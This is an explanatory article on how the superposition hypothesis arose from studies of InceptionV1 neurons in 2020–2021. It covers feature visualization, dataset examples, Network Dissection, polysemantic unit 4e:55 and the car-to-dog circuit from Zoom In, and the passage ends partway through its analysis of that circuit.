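# How the Superposition Hypothesis Emerged from Vision Models in 2020 and 2021

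## InceptionV1 and the tools used to study its neurons

The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the hypothesis, a network spreads some features over many neurons, which lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) proposed it in the essay *Zoom In* after thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Most of their examples came from one image classifier, InceptionV1.

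### The network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which passes an image through a stack of layers, each applying its own set of small filters at every position of its input. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), most of them at Google, introduced it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* as GoogLeNet, a name still in use. It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. About a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog, which is probably why so many of the network's neurons respond to parts of dogs.

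InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The OpenAI team called the nine larger layers after them mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Researchers usually shorten these names and add a channel number, so 4b:409 means channel 409 of mixed4b. The layers widen from 64 channels in conv2d0 to 1,024 in mixed5b. Early layers respond to edges and textures, while later layers respond to things like wheels and floppy ears.

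Each mixed layer has four parallel branches that take the same input. One applies a 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at a single position. Two others use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then apply 3×3 or 5×5 filters. The last takes the maximum over a small neighborhood and applies a 1×1 convolution to the result. The layer then concatenates the four sets of channels (in mixed3a, 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256). The designers wanted to save computation, but the branches also turned out to group neurons by type. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons.

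Distill, the online journal that published the OpenAI team's work, said InceptionV1 had around 10,000 neurons. The channel counts published by Szegedy and colleagues total 5,808 for the outputs of the twelve layers above, so the larger figure presumably includes other units. Either number is small enough for a group of people to look at every neuron. The network may also be unusually easy to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could make sense of units from nine vision models. None of the modern models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest seemed harder.

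### Neurons and directions

A neuron, in this literature, is one channel of a layer. The same neuron runs on every patch of the image, so a single picture can yield hundreds of values for it. At any one position the calculation is short. The neuron multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For two inputs:

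output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose a curve detector has a bias of −1 and two inputs, one from an earlier detector for curves in the same orientation, with weight 2, and one from an earlier detector for the opposite orientation, with weight −1.5. These numbers are invented, but the pattern of excitation and inhibition is the one Olah and colleagues found. If the two earlier detectors output 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the neuron outputs 3.5. If they output 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 4.5 − 1 = −3.5, and the neuron outputs 0. Real neurons have many more inputs and can output 0 most of the time. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured one such detector, 3b:379, across ImageNet and found that it fires in 11% of cases.

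The outputs of all n neurons in a layer at one position form a list, h = (h₁, …, hₙ), which is a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. For mixed4c, n is 512. A direction in this space is a linear combination of neurons, defined by a list of coefficients v and computed as the dot product h·v = h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ. A single neuron is the direction with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For example, if a layer has two neurons with outputs (3, 4), the direction (1, 0) gives the first neuron's output, 3, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

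The weighted sum in the formula above is a dot product, so each neuron responds to a direction in the previous layer, usually one that combines many neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which provide a basis for English but are less informative than words about what English can express.

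There is some reason to expect single neurons to be special, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so treats the axes of the space differently from other directions. Early evidence supported this but was not decisive. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. It also found that directions can be added meaningfully. For example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics produced a direction for black-and-white mosaics.

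### Feature visualization

Feature visualization adjusts an image to raise the activation of a chosen neuron while keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert typically ran 2,560 steps. The procedure works equally well for a direction v, with h·v in place of the neuron's activation.

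Without constraints, optimization produces images full of high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. One constraint is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, although this also suppresses genuine edges. Another is to require that the image still excite the neuron strongly after small random changes. The 2017 recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it slightly at every step. A third is to train a second model on real images and search only among images that model can generate. This gives the most realistic results, but it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the related concern that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases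 of their own.

The method is useful mainly because it can separate what activates a neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) used neuron 4b:409 as an example. The photographs that activate this neuron show dogs' heads, but similar photographs would also activate a neuron that responded only to snouts, or to a type of fur found on the head. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, so the neuron seems to respond to the combination.

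The method shows an extreme example of what activates a neuron, and often only one of several, because a neuron may respond to quite different things and a single optimization run can settle on one of them. To address this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced several images at once and added a diversity term, which favors images that differ from each other. They used this term to obtain cats, foxes and cars from unit 4e:55. However, the term can also introduce irrelevant objects into the images, and even a varied set of extreme images doesn't show how the neuron behaves when it fires weakly.

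Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic doubt in *Don't trust your eyes*. They optimized images for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, an optimized cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an airplane would be. They also modified the network so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They advise using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and looking at real images alongside it.

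This is a serious warning, but it is less clear how much it applies to the OpenAI work. The comparison covered class units at the end of the network, whereas the team mostly studied neurons in earlier layers, closer to the pixels. An optimized image also does activate its neuron, because it is generated to do so, but it is uncertain whether the neuron fires for the same reasons when the input is a photograph.

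### Dataset examples

The other tool, dataset examples, is simpler. Researchers run a large collection of real images through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The sorted images show what the neuron responds to in practice and can reveal a second kind of stimulus that an optimized image missed. They can also correct a misreading. For example, the plain visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes, but the dataset examples included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur, which fits much better with a detector for fur texture.

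The images that most strongly activate a neuron may share a feature that is only correlated with what the neuron detects. Many of the top photographs for neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who saw only those might mistake it for a clock detector. Looking only at the strongest examples can also hide a model's flaws. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that was visible among images of middling activation but not among the strongest examples.

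Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron 3b:379 across its whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. Strong activations very reliably indicated a curve. But strong activations are rare, and when the team weighted images by how much they contribute to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. This is plausible, since some images labeled as curveless turned out to contain faint curves on closer inspection, but the neuron could still have a rare second function.

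*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimized or natural images better help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. Participants studied reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimized images and 92% after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The natural images had some advantage because the test images were also photographs.

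A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether feature visualizations give people causal insight into a unit's activations, which is supposed to be their strength. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a patch covered in a different place, and predicted which would activate the unit more. Their accuracy was 68% with optimized images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including natural images, and 60% with no reference images. The theoretical advantage of optimized images was therefore hard to detect in people's predictions. Neither the follow-up nor the earlier experiment asked participants to find a neuron's second, unrelated stimulus, which is the task that matters most for the superposition hypothesis.

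### The Circuits thread

*Zoom In* appeared on March 10, 2020 as the opening article of the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles about InceptionV1 and similar networks, with room for outside experts to comment. Distill described the contents as early-stage exploratory research. The project aimed to reverse engineer a network, which Olah compared in a talk to reading a computer program whose variables have lost their names. The weights between neurons become readable only once one has worked out what each neuron stands for.

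Olah and colleagues built the essay around three claims, which they called speculative and deliberately stated strongly. They cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of them right and one badly wrong.

Their first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. Their glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input. It assigns a number to each image or patch, ideally one that tracks a describable property such as the presence of a curve. Often the direction is a single neuron. They studied curve detectors most thoroughly. Besides using the two tools above, the team rotated photographs and saw one detector stop firing as the next one started, and drew artificial curves to see which ones activated the neurons most. They also set the weights of a small network by hand and obtained detectors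 that behaved much like the originals. They had far less evidence for most neurons.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be understood. A circuit is a set of features in adjacent layers and the weights between them. For instance, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation, with one weight for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one finds pieces of curve in the right places. The team got this single grid by multiplying the branch's 1×1 and 5×5 convolutions together and ignoring the ReLU between them. Claims like this can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

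The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. The team acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for this. They had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Those are low-level features, and the team left open whether they were typical.

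A year later, Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. They published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in Distill on March 4, 2021, separately from the thread. All eight authors except Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, also contributed to the thread.

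## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, 2013 to 2019

Before anyone tried to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons meant anything. They often named a neuron after what the dataset examples that activated it most strongly had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same procedure to random directions in activation space, and it seemed to work equally well.

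### Neurons and random directions

The team searched a set of held-out images for those that most activated a neuron, and then for those with the largest dot product h·v, where v is a random direction. In each case they looked for a common theme among the top images.

They did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. One MNIST neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet rows also looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. The team concluded that the semantic information lies in the activation space as a whole, not in individual neurons.

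This was weak evidence for such a broad claim. The team judged a few printed rows by eye, gave no counts, and acknowledged that a neuron's top images don't explain how it behaves on other inputs. Some of their labels already contained an "or", such as one that described a neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. The positions above that level, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask M. If L is the region labeled with some concept, the neuron's score for that concept is the intersection over union:

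IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Both areas are totals over the whole dataset. A neuron counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts it has detectors for. To check the labels, the team showed human raters the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people.

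The main experiment used the 256 neurons of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognize places. A random rotation replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer could undo a rotation exactly, so rotation loses no information and the drop must come from the choice of axes.

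In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and interpretability dropped in both. When they retrained the top layers of a network on rotated activations, it reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with the original axes. A network can therefore classify almost as well without interpretable neurons, but ordinary training produces them anyway.

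The reason for this is less clear. Researchers usually suspect ReLU, because it acts on each neuron separately. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers a more specific hypothesis, that the interpretable neurons are the ones that fire while others are silent. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, made neurons markedly less interpretable. They suspected that it helps a network rotate its axes as it learns.

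The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction that detected heads. Its top images looked highly consistent, but it scored lower across the whole dataset than the best single neuron. Anyone who looked only at the top images, as the 2013 team did, could easily miss this difference.

However, the 2017 score doesn't show whether a neuron responds to only one concept. The threshold is lenient. If a neuron's mask and a concept each cover 100 pixels and overlap on 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042, which is enough to pass. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each neuron. Suppose a neuron's mask covers every cat and every car in the dataset, and cats and cars take up equal areas. Its score for cats would be 0.5, far above the threshold, and it would count as a detector for just one of the two. The 80% drop under rotation therefore shows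 that neurons are special directions, but many of the neurons counted as detectors could still respond to several unrelated things.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described their experience as broadly consistent with both studies, since random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They gave no counts either, and they had hand-picked the random directions they displayed. They said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

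In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that at least some concepts must involve combinations of channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network might need to make sense of a complex scene. The superposition hypothesis later relied on a similar counting argument. To test their claim, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for every channel in a layer so that the weighted sum would pick out a given Broden concept, and compared this with the best single channel.

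In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88% at detecting whether it was present. On the detection task, performance for most types of concept leveled off at around 50 channels. Individual channels were also useful for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts on the outlining task.

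These numbers should be interpreted carefully, because a classifier with 256 inputs will often beat one with a single input, whether or not the network itself combines those channels in the same way. Some concepts also have to share channels when concepts outnumber channels by more than ten to one, as they did in the first layer. The concepts that share a channel may be related. One channel that Fong and Vedaldi singled out matched sheep, horses and cows, and they read it as a detector for the torsos of farm animals. Their study supports the view that neurons and concepts don't match one to one, but it leaves open whether any neuron combines unrelated things.

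### Why one optimized image is not enough

To find neurons that respond to unrelated things, researchers first needed a way to see everything a neuron responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) addressed this problem. Its standard example is the output neuron for the class "grocery store", which should fire both for rows of fruit and for a storefront seen from the parking lot. The paper called these different kinds of input "facets".

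Ordinary feature visualization handles facets badly because nothing in the procedure specifies which one to draw. Different parts of the image may develop toward different facets, producing a jumble of fragments, or one facet may take over the whole image. When the team started the optimization from a blend of two photographs showing different facets of a class, the result often settled on one and rarely mixed them. Rerunning the procedure from new random noise doesn't help much because it usually leads back to the same picture, as earlier researchers had found.

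The solution was to choose the starting point. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", in a variant of AlexNet, the method works as follows:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations each produces in a late layer.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers, then to a point on a plane, placing images that the network represents similarly close together.
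3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest its center, which gives a blurry picture with the typical colors and layout of that group.
5. Start the optimization from this average instead of from noise.

For bell peppers, this produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For movie theaters, it produced images of rows of seats and of the building's exterior at night. But the researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues left open how to find the true number of facets.

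All of these facets belong to one concept. The team then applied the method to neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 validation images (out of 50,000) that most activated each one. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, while those in higher convolutional layers had more varied ones. In the two fully connected layers just before the output, many neurons seemed to be mixtures of very different things. The image generated for one neuron looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. Its top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so the team first suggested that it might detect "something underwater".

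The paper's supplement complicates this reading, because the same neuron also fired for bells, human faces and trucks among the 1,000 images. When the team started the optimization from an average of faces or of automobiles, it still produced something like a turtle wearing goggles. For another neuron, starting from a photocopier or a truck led to a yellow dog. Another version of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. So the method recovered the facets of a single concept well but failed on the neurons whose facets seemed unrelated.

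Nguyen and colleagues traced the turtle neuron's activation back to the pixels responsible for it. The heatmaps confirmed that the neuron fired for divers, sharks and turtles, but also for a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. In all four of the neuron's optimized images, the most important feature was a circular pattern that looked like goggles. The neuron might detect a round shape common to all these things. It could also be a true amalgam with one dominant facet, as the team tentatively believed, or make sense only as part of a larger group of neurons. The team did not decide between these explanations.

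### Unit 4e:55

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a clearer case in InceptionV1 in 2017. They used a diversity term, which penalizes the optimized images for resembling each other. Resemblance is hard to define in a way that ignores trivial changes, such as the same cat moved to the left, so they borrowed a measure from work on imitating artistic styles.

For each image, consider the activations hᵢ(x, y) of channel i at each position. The Gram matrix G of the image has one entry for every pair of channels:

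Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(x, y) · hⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

An entry is large if the two channels fire strongly in the same places. The sum discards the places themselves, so G records which textures and parts an image contains, and which occur together, but not where they are. The diversity term compares these matrices across images:

C = −Σ cos(Gᵃ, Gᵇ), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

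Here cos is the cosine similarity. Each matrix is written out as one long vector, and cos is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes. It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The optimization raises both C and the neuron's activation.

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for metal, and that two images each activate the fur channel with strength 2 at two positions. Both Gram matrices have 8 in the fur–fur entry and 0 elsewhere, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the second image activates the metal channel instead, its 8 moves to the metal–metal entry and the similarity falls to 0. This change improves the diversity term, and it improves the overall objective as long as the target neuron's activation doesn't fall too much. The activation would fall only a little if the neuron responds to both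 fur and metal, but would nearly disappear if it responds only to fur.

For most neurons, the varied images formed a reasonably coherent set. One unit in mixed5a, for example, produced several kinds of balls. The set for channel 55 of mixed4e, however, contained cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* gave it as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", and concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding a network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interpretability researchers have since increasingly turned from neurons to other units of analysis, partly because so many neurons are polysemantic.

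In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and colleagues returned to 4e:55 as their main example of a polysemantic neuron. They now described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and no longer mentioned foxes. Since faces and legs both belong to cats, the puzzling combination is cats and cars. Neither description includes an estimate of how much of the neuron's activation comes from each.

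### Cat eyes and headlights

One objection is that 4e:55 may detect a single feature that cats and cars share. A cat's face has two round, shiny eyes placed symmetrically, and the front of a car has two round, shiny headlights. If the neuron responds to that arrangement, it has one meaning, and people have described it badly.

The objection is plausible because the same explanation could also apply to other neurons in the network. In *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which covers every channel in the nine mixed layers, Schubert noted that neurons reacting to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d. In mixed4e, many neurons react to more than one concept, but the concepts usually still look alike. One neuron reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have similar shapes. Another reacts to turtle shells and fretted instruments, where the resemblance is harder to see.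 Zhou and colleagues found a similar case in the same architecture trained on places, where one unit in this layer matched white ellipsoids and jets. They called such cases generalizations of a concept.

For 4e:55, the essay replied briefly that feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared feature. Goh and colleagues gave a fuller version in a note to their 2021 article on CLIP. When a neuron seemed polysemantic, they considered whether the stimuli shared a feature, in which case the neuron wasn't really polysemantic, or whether the neuron responded to two unrelated cases. They usually relied on feature visualization to decide. For 4e:55, they explicitly considered the resemblance between cat eyes and car lights but rejected it as the explanation, because one facet showed a coherent cat's head, "whiskers and all",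 and another showed the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron computes OR(cat, car).

Optimization changes pixels only to raise the neuron's activation, apart from the constraints that keep the image readable. Optimizing an image for a neuron that detected only pairs of shiny circles should therefore produce just those circles, because adding whiskers or chrome would not raise the activation. If whiskers appear reliably, the most likely reason is that they make the neuron fire more.

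"OR" is slightly loose here because a neuron adds up its inputs, so a cat and a car together can excite it more than either alone. In an invented example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2·cat + 2·car − 1) outputs 1 for a cat, 1 for a car and 3 for both. The claim requires that either one can activate the neuron without the other.

This is a good argument, but it has two gaps. First, the diversity term rewards images for being different, so the differences between them are partly a product of the method. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that this pressure can add unrelated details, "such as eyes", which matters for a neuron whose interpretation involves cat faces. A whole head with whiskers or a car body is harder to explain as a stray detail, so this gap probably doesn't defeat the argument. Second, the shared feature could play a part even if the visualizations are accurate. The neuron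 might respond to round shiny pairs, more strongly to cats' heads and more strongly still to car fronts. The whiskers and chrome rule out a neuron that detects *only* the shared feature, but the resemblance could still contribute to the response or have helped bring the two stimuli together during training.

### How far feature visualization can be trusted

The reply also relies on the assumption that an optimized image shows how a neuron responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2023 by tampering with networks in two ways, testing an ordinary network, and giving a proof.

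The first method of tampering relies on optimized images looking nothing like photographs at any stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The team trained a small classifier to tell the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. They then wired it to a feather unit and a donut unit in InceptionV1 to form a combined unit, which copied the feather unit when the input was a photograph and the donut unit when it was an optimized image. Feature visualization of the combined unit would show a donut, although the unit responded to feathers in normal use.

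The team's second method did not need a classifier. Optimized images usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the team added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the level photographs can produce. In a ResNet-50, a later image classifier, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer look almost identical without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

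These demonstrations don't count directly against 4e:55, because nobody tampered with it. They show that what excites a neuron most can differ from what usually excites it. The test on the unmodified InceptionV1 gives some reason to think this also happens without tampering, since an optimized image of a cat and a photograph of one activated quite different neurons through most of the network. Their activations became more similar in the last third of the layers, but the signal that reaches 4e:55 passes through the earlier layers first, so an optimized cat's head might excite it by a route that real cats seldom use.

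Suppose someone knows which images produce a neuron's highest and lowest outputs, knows those two values, and wants to predict the neuron's output for every other image. Guessing the midpoint of the two values every time gives an error of at most half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method and any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and even if the neuron's output is known to be a convex function of the image.

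The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and the neurons of trained networks are evidently not the worst case. Borowski and colleagues found that people could use optimized images to predict activations far better than chance. Their results also confirm that seeing several images helps. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, their accuracy fell to 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. However, participants chose between photographs from the extremes of each channel's activations, which is the easiest case.

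The OpenAI team also looked at dataset examples, as Geirhos and colleagues advise, although those can be manipulated too. The claim that neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic has two parts: that it fires for both cats and cars, and that it does so for unrelated reasons. Photographs can establish the first part without any optimization. If pictures of cats and pictures of cars both activate the neuron strongly, then it responds to both, whether or not feature visualization is reliable. But every photograph of a cat's face includes the eyes, and nearly every photograph of a car's front includes the headlights, so sorting photographs by activation can't show whether the neuron responds to these or to the whiskers and the chrome. The second part therefore rests mainly on feature visualization, whose reliability is in question.

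Looking beyond the top images would narrow the gap somewhat. Fong and Vedaldi argued in 2018 that researchers should sample examples from the whole range of a neuron's responses. When they did so for dogs and airplanes, the regions picked out by the best single channel made sense only for the examples it handled best. For 4e:55, photographs of cats with their eyes closed, cars seen from the side, and pairs of round lights on things other than cats or cars would help distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would be to cover the eyes or the headlights in a photograph and measure how much of the activation remains.

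## The car detector and the naming of superposition, March 2020

Photographs and optimized images may show that a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but they can't show why training produced such a neuron. To find out, Olah and colleagues looked at the network's weights. They followed a car feature through three layers, from mixed4b to mixed4d, and reported that a neuron devoted to cars passes its signal on to neurons that mainly detect dogs. They did not trace the inputs of 4e:55, their main example of a polysemantic neuron, which is in the next layer. The essay's case for superposition rests on this one circuit, which takes up only a few paragraphs.

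### From windows and wheels to dog detectors

The car detector is 4c:447. Olah and colleagues' diagram connects it to three neurons in the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491. It detects windows with the upper part of its filter and wheels with the lower part. Judging by the branch sizes in the original GoogLeNet paper, channel 447 belongs to the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, so the filter covers a 5×5 grid of positions in mixed4b.

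The arrangement matters because windows and wheels are common on their own. A stripped-down version of the neuron, with invented weights, would be:

car = max(0, windows above + wheels below − 1)

A house has windows above but no wheels below, so the neuron outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A bicycle also gives 0, and a car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) drew this template for a car neuron in *Visualizing Weights*. Each position in the filter has one weight per input channel, and together these weights define a direction in the previous layer's activation space. The team ran feature visualization on each direction and got a grid of small pictures with windows above wheels. They pointed out that the method gives only one picture per position, so it can't reveal a position that responds to several very different things. The grid supports the template but is weak evidence that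 the neuron responds only to cars.

Olah and colleagues found that in mixed4d the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that "seem to primarily be doing something else", in particular detecting dogs, rather than using another dedicated car detector. Their diagram connects 4c:447 to 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417. If they are right, a photograph of a car should activate these neurons somewhat even when it contains no dog.

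Going by the same branch sizes, 4d:241 and 4d:277 belong to the 3×3 branch of mixed4d, and 4d:417 belongs to the 5×5 branch. In both branches, a 1×1 convolution followed by a ReLU first reduces the 512 channels of mixed4c to a bottleneck, which has 144 channels in the 3×3 branch and 32 in the 5×5 branch. As with the curve detectors, the team multiplied the weights on either side of the bottleneck and ignored this ReLU, so the resulting connection weights are approximate.

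Ignoring the ReLU when multiplying out the weights can hide a real connection. Suppose the car neuron feeds one bottleneck channel with weight 1 and another with weight −1, and a dog neuron adds up both channels with weight 1. The multiplied-out weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if the car neuron had no effect. But when the car neuron outputs 1, the ReLU sets the second channel to 0 and leaves the first at 1, so the dog neuron receives 1. *Visualizing Weights* gives a real example, the boundary detector 3b:345. Some neurons two layers back excite it in one context and inhibit it in another, and the two effects largely cancel when the weights are multiplied out.

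For the car circuit, the opposite error would matter more. If a bottleneck channel had a bias of −2, a car alone would never activate it, and a multiplied-out weight of 1 would describe a connection that has no effect. This probably isn't true of all the connections in the diagram. To rule it out, the team would have had to show the network photographs of cars and record how the three dog neurons responded, but they reported no such measurement.

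### Dog heads facing left and right

A neuron can combine different kinds of input without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues showed this in the same essay with another circuit, which detects dogs' heads.

The circuit spans four layers, from 3b:303 and 3b:404 to 4c:254 and 4c:407. For three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. It then adds the pathways to produce neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases".

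The following formulas, again invented, show the effect of the inhibition:

L = max(0, left − right)

R = max(0, right − left)

head = L + R

A head facing left gives L = 1 and R = 0, so the last neuron outputs 1. A head facing right also produces an output of 1. Equal evidence for both directions at the same position gives 0, because the two pathways cancel each other. The team therefore described the circuit as having some properties of XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

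The weights also have a sensible spatial layout. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. In the final step, the regions that excite the combined neuron extend from the center in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts end up at the same point. The team was somewhat surprised that training produced this, because a network could have recognized dogs more crudely, by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They noted that the later neurons also receive information about parts of heads by more direct routes, so the two pathways aren't the whole mechanism.

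The dog-head circuit and the car circuit both end in neurons that receive excitation from two different sources. The essay's glossary treats polysemantic features as multifaceted features whose cases are unrelated. How the rest of the network must use the signal is a firmer test of whether cases are unrelated than opinion. Later layers can identify a dog's breed without information about which way its head is facing, so they can use the combined neuron as it is. But ImageNet has no class for "dog or car", so if a neuron responds to both, later layers have to separate them again before the network can give the right answer. Much of the case for superposition depends on whether they can.

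### The argument from the car circuit

Laid out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. Mixed4c contains a pure car neuron.
2. Mixed4d has no pure car neuron. Several of its neurons respond to cars in addition to their main subject, which is usually dogs.
3. The network had therefore already separated cars from everything else, and mixed them with dogs afterward. Polysemantic neurons don't arise only because a network processes two things together and can't keep them apart.
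4. Mixing saves neurons, which the network can use for more important tasks.
5. Mixing does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, because a later layer can still work out which of them was present.

From this, Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", meaning that training favors them because they are useful. They were more cautious about polysemantic neurons in general, which they said "seem to result" from superposition.

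Only the claims about what the two layers contain are observations, and even those are incomplete. The team reported far less evidence for 4c:447 than for the curve detectors, and "pure" is a strong description, because a rare second stimulus is easy to miss. The claim that mixed4d has no car detector of its own covers all 528 neurons in the layer, but the text describes no systematic search. A feature spread thinly over many neurons is also hard to trace. In *Visualizing Weights*, the team explained that they usually looked at the largest weights and didn't know how much the long tail of small ones mattered.

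The best part of the argument is the step from these observations to the claim that mixing was avoidable. If 4c:447 is close to pure, the network had already separated dogs from cars, so the mixing can't be explained by their sharing so many edges, textures and curves that a network can't easily separate them by the middle layers.

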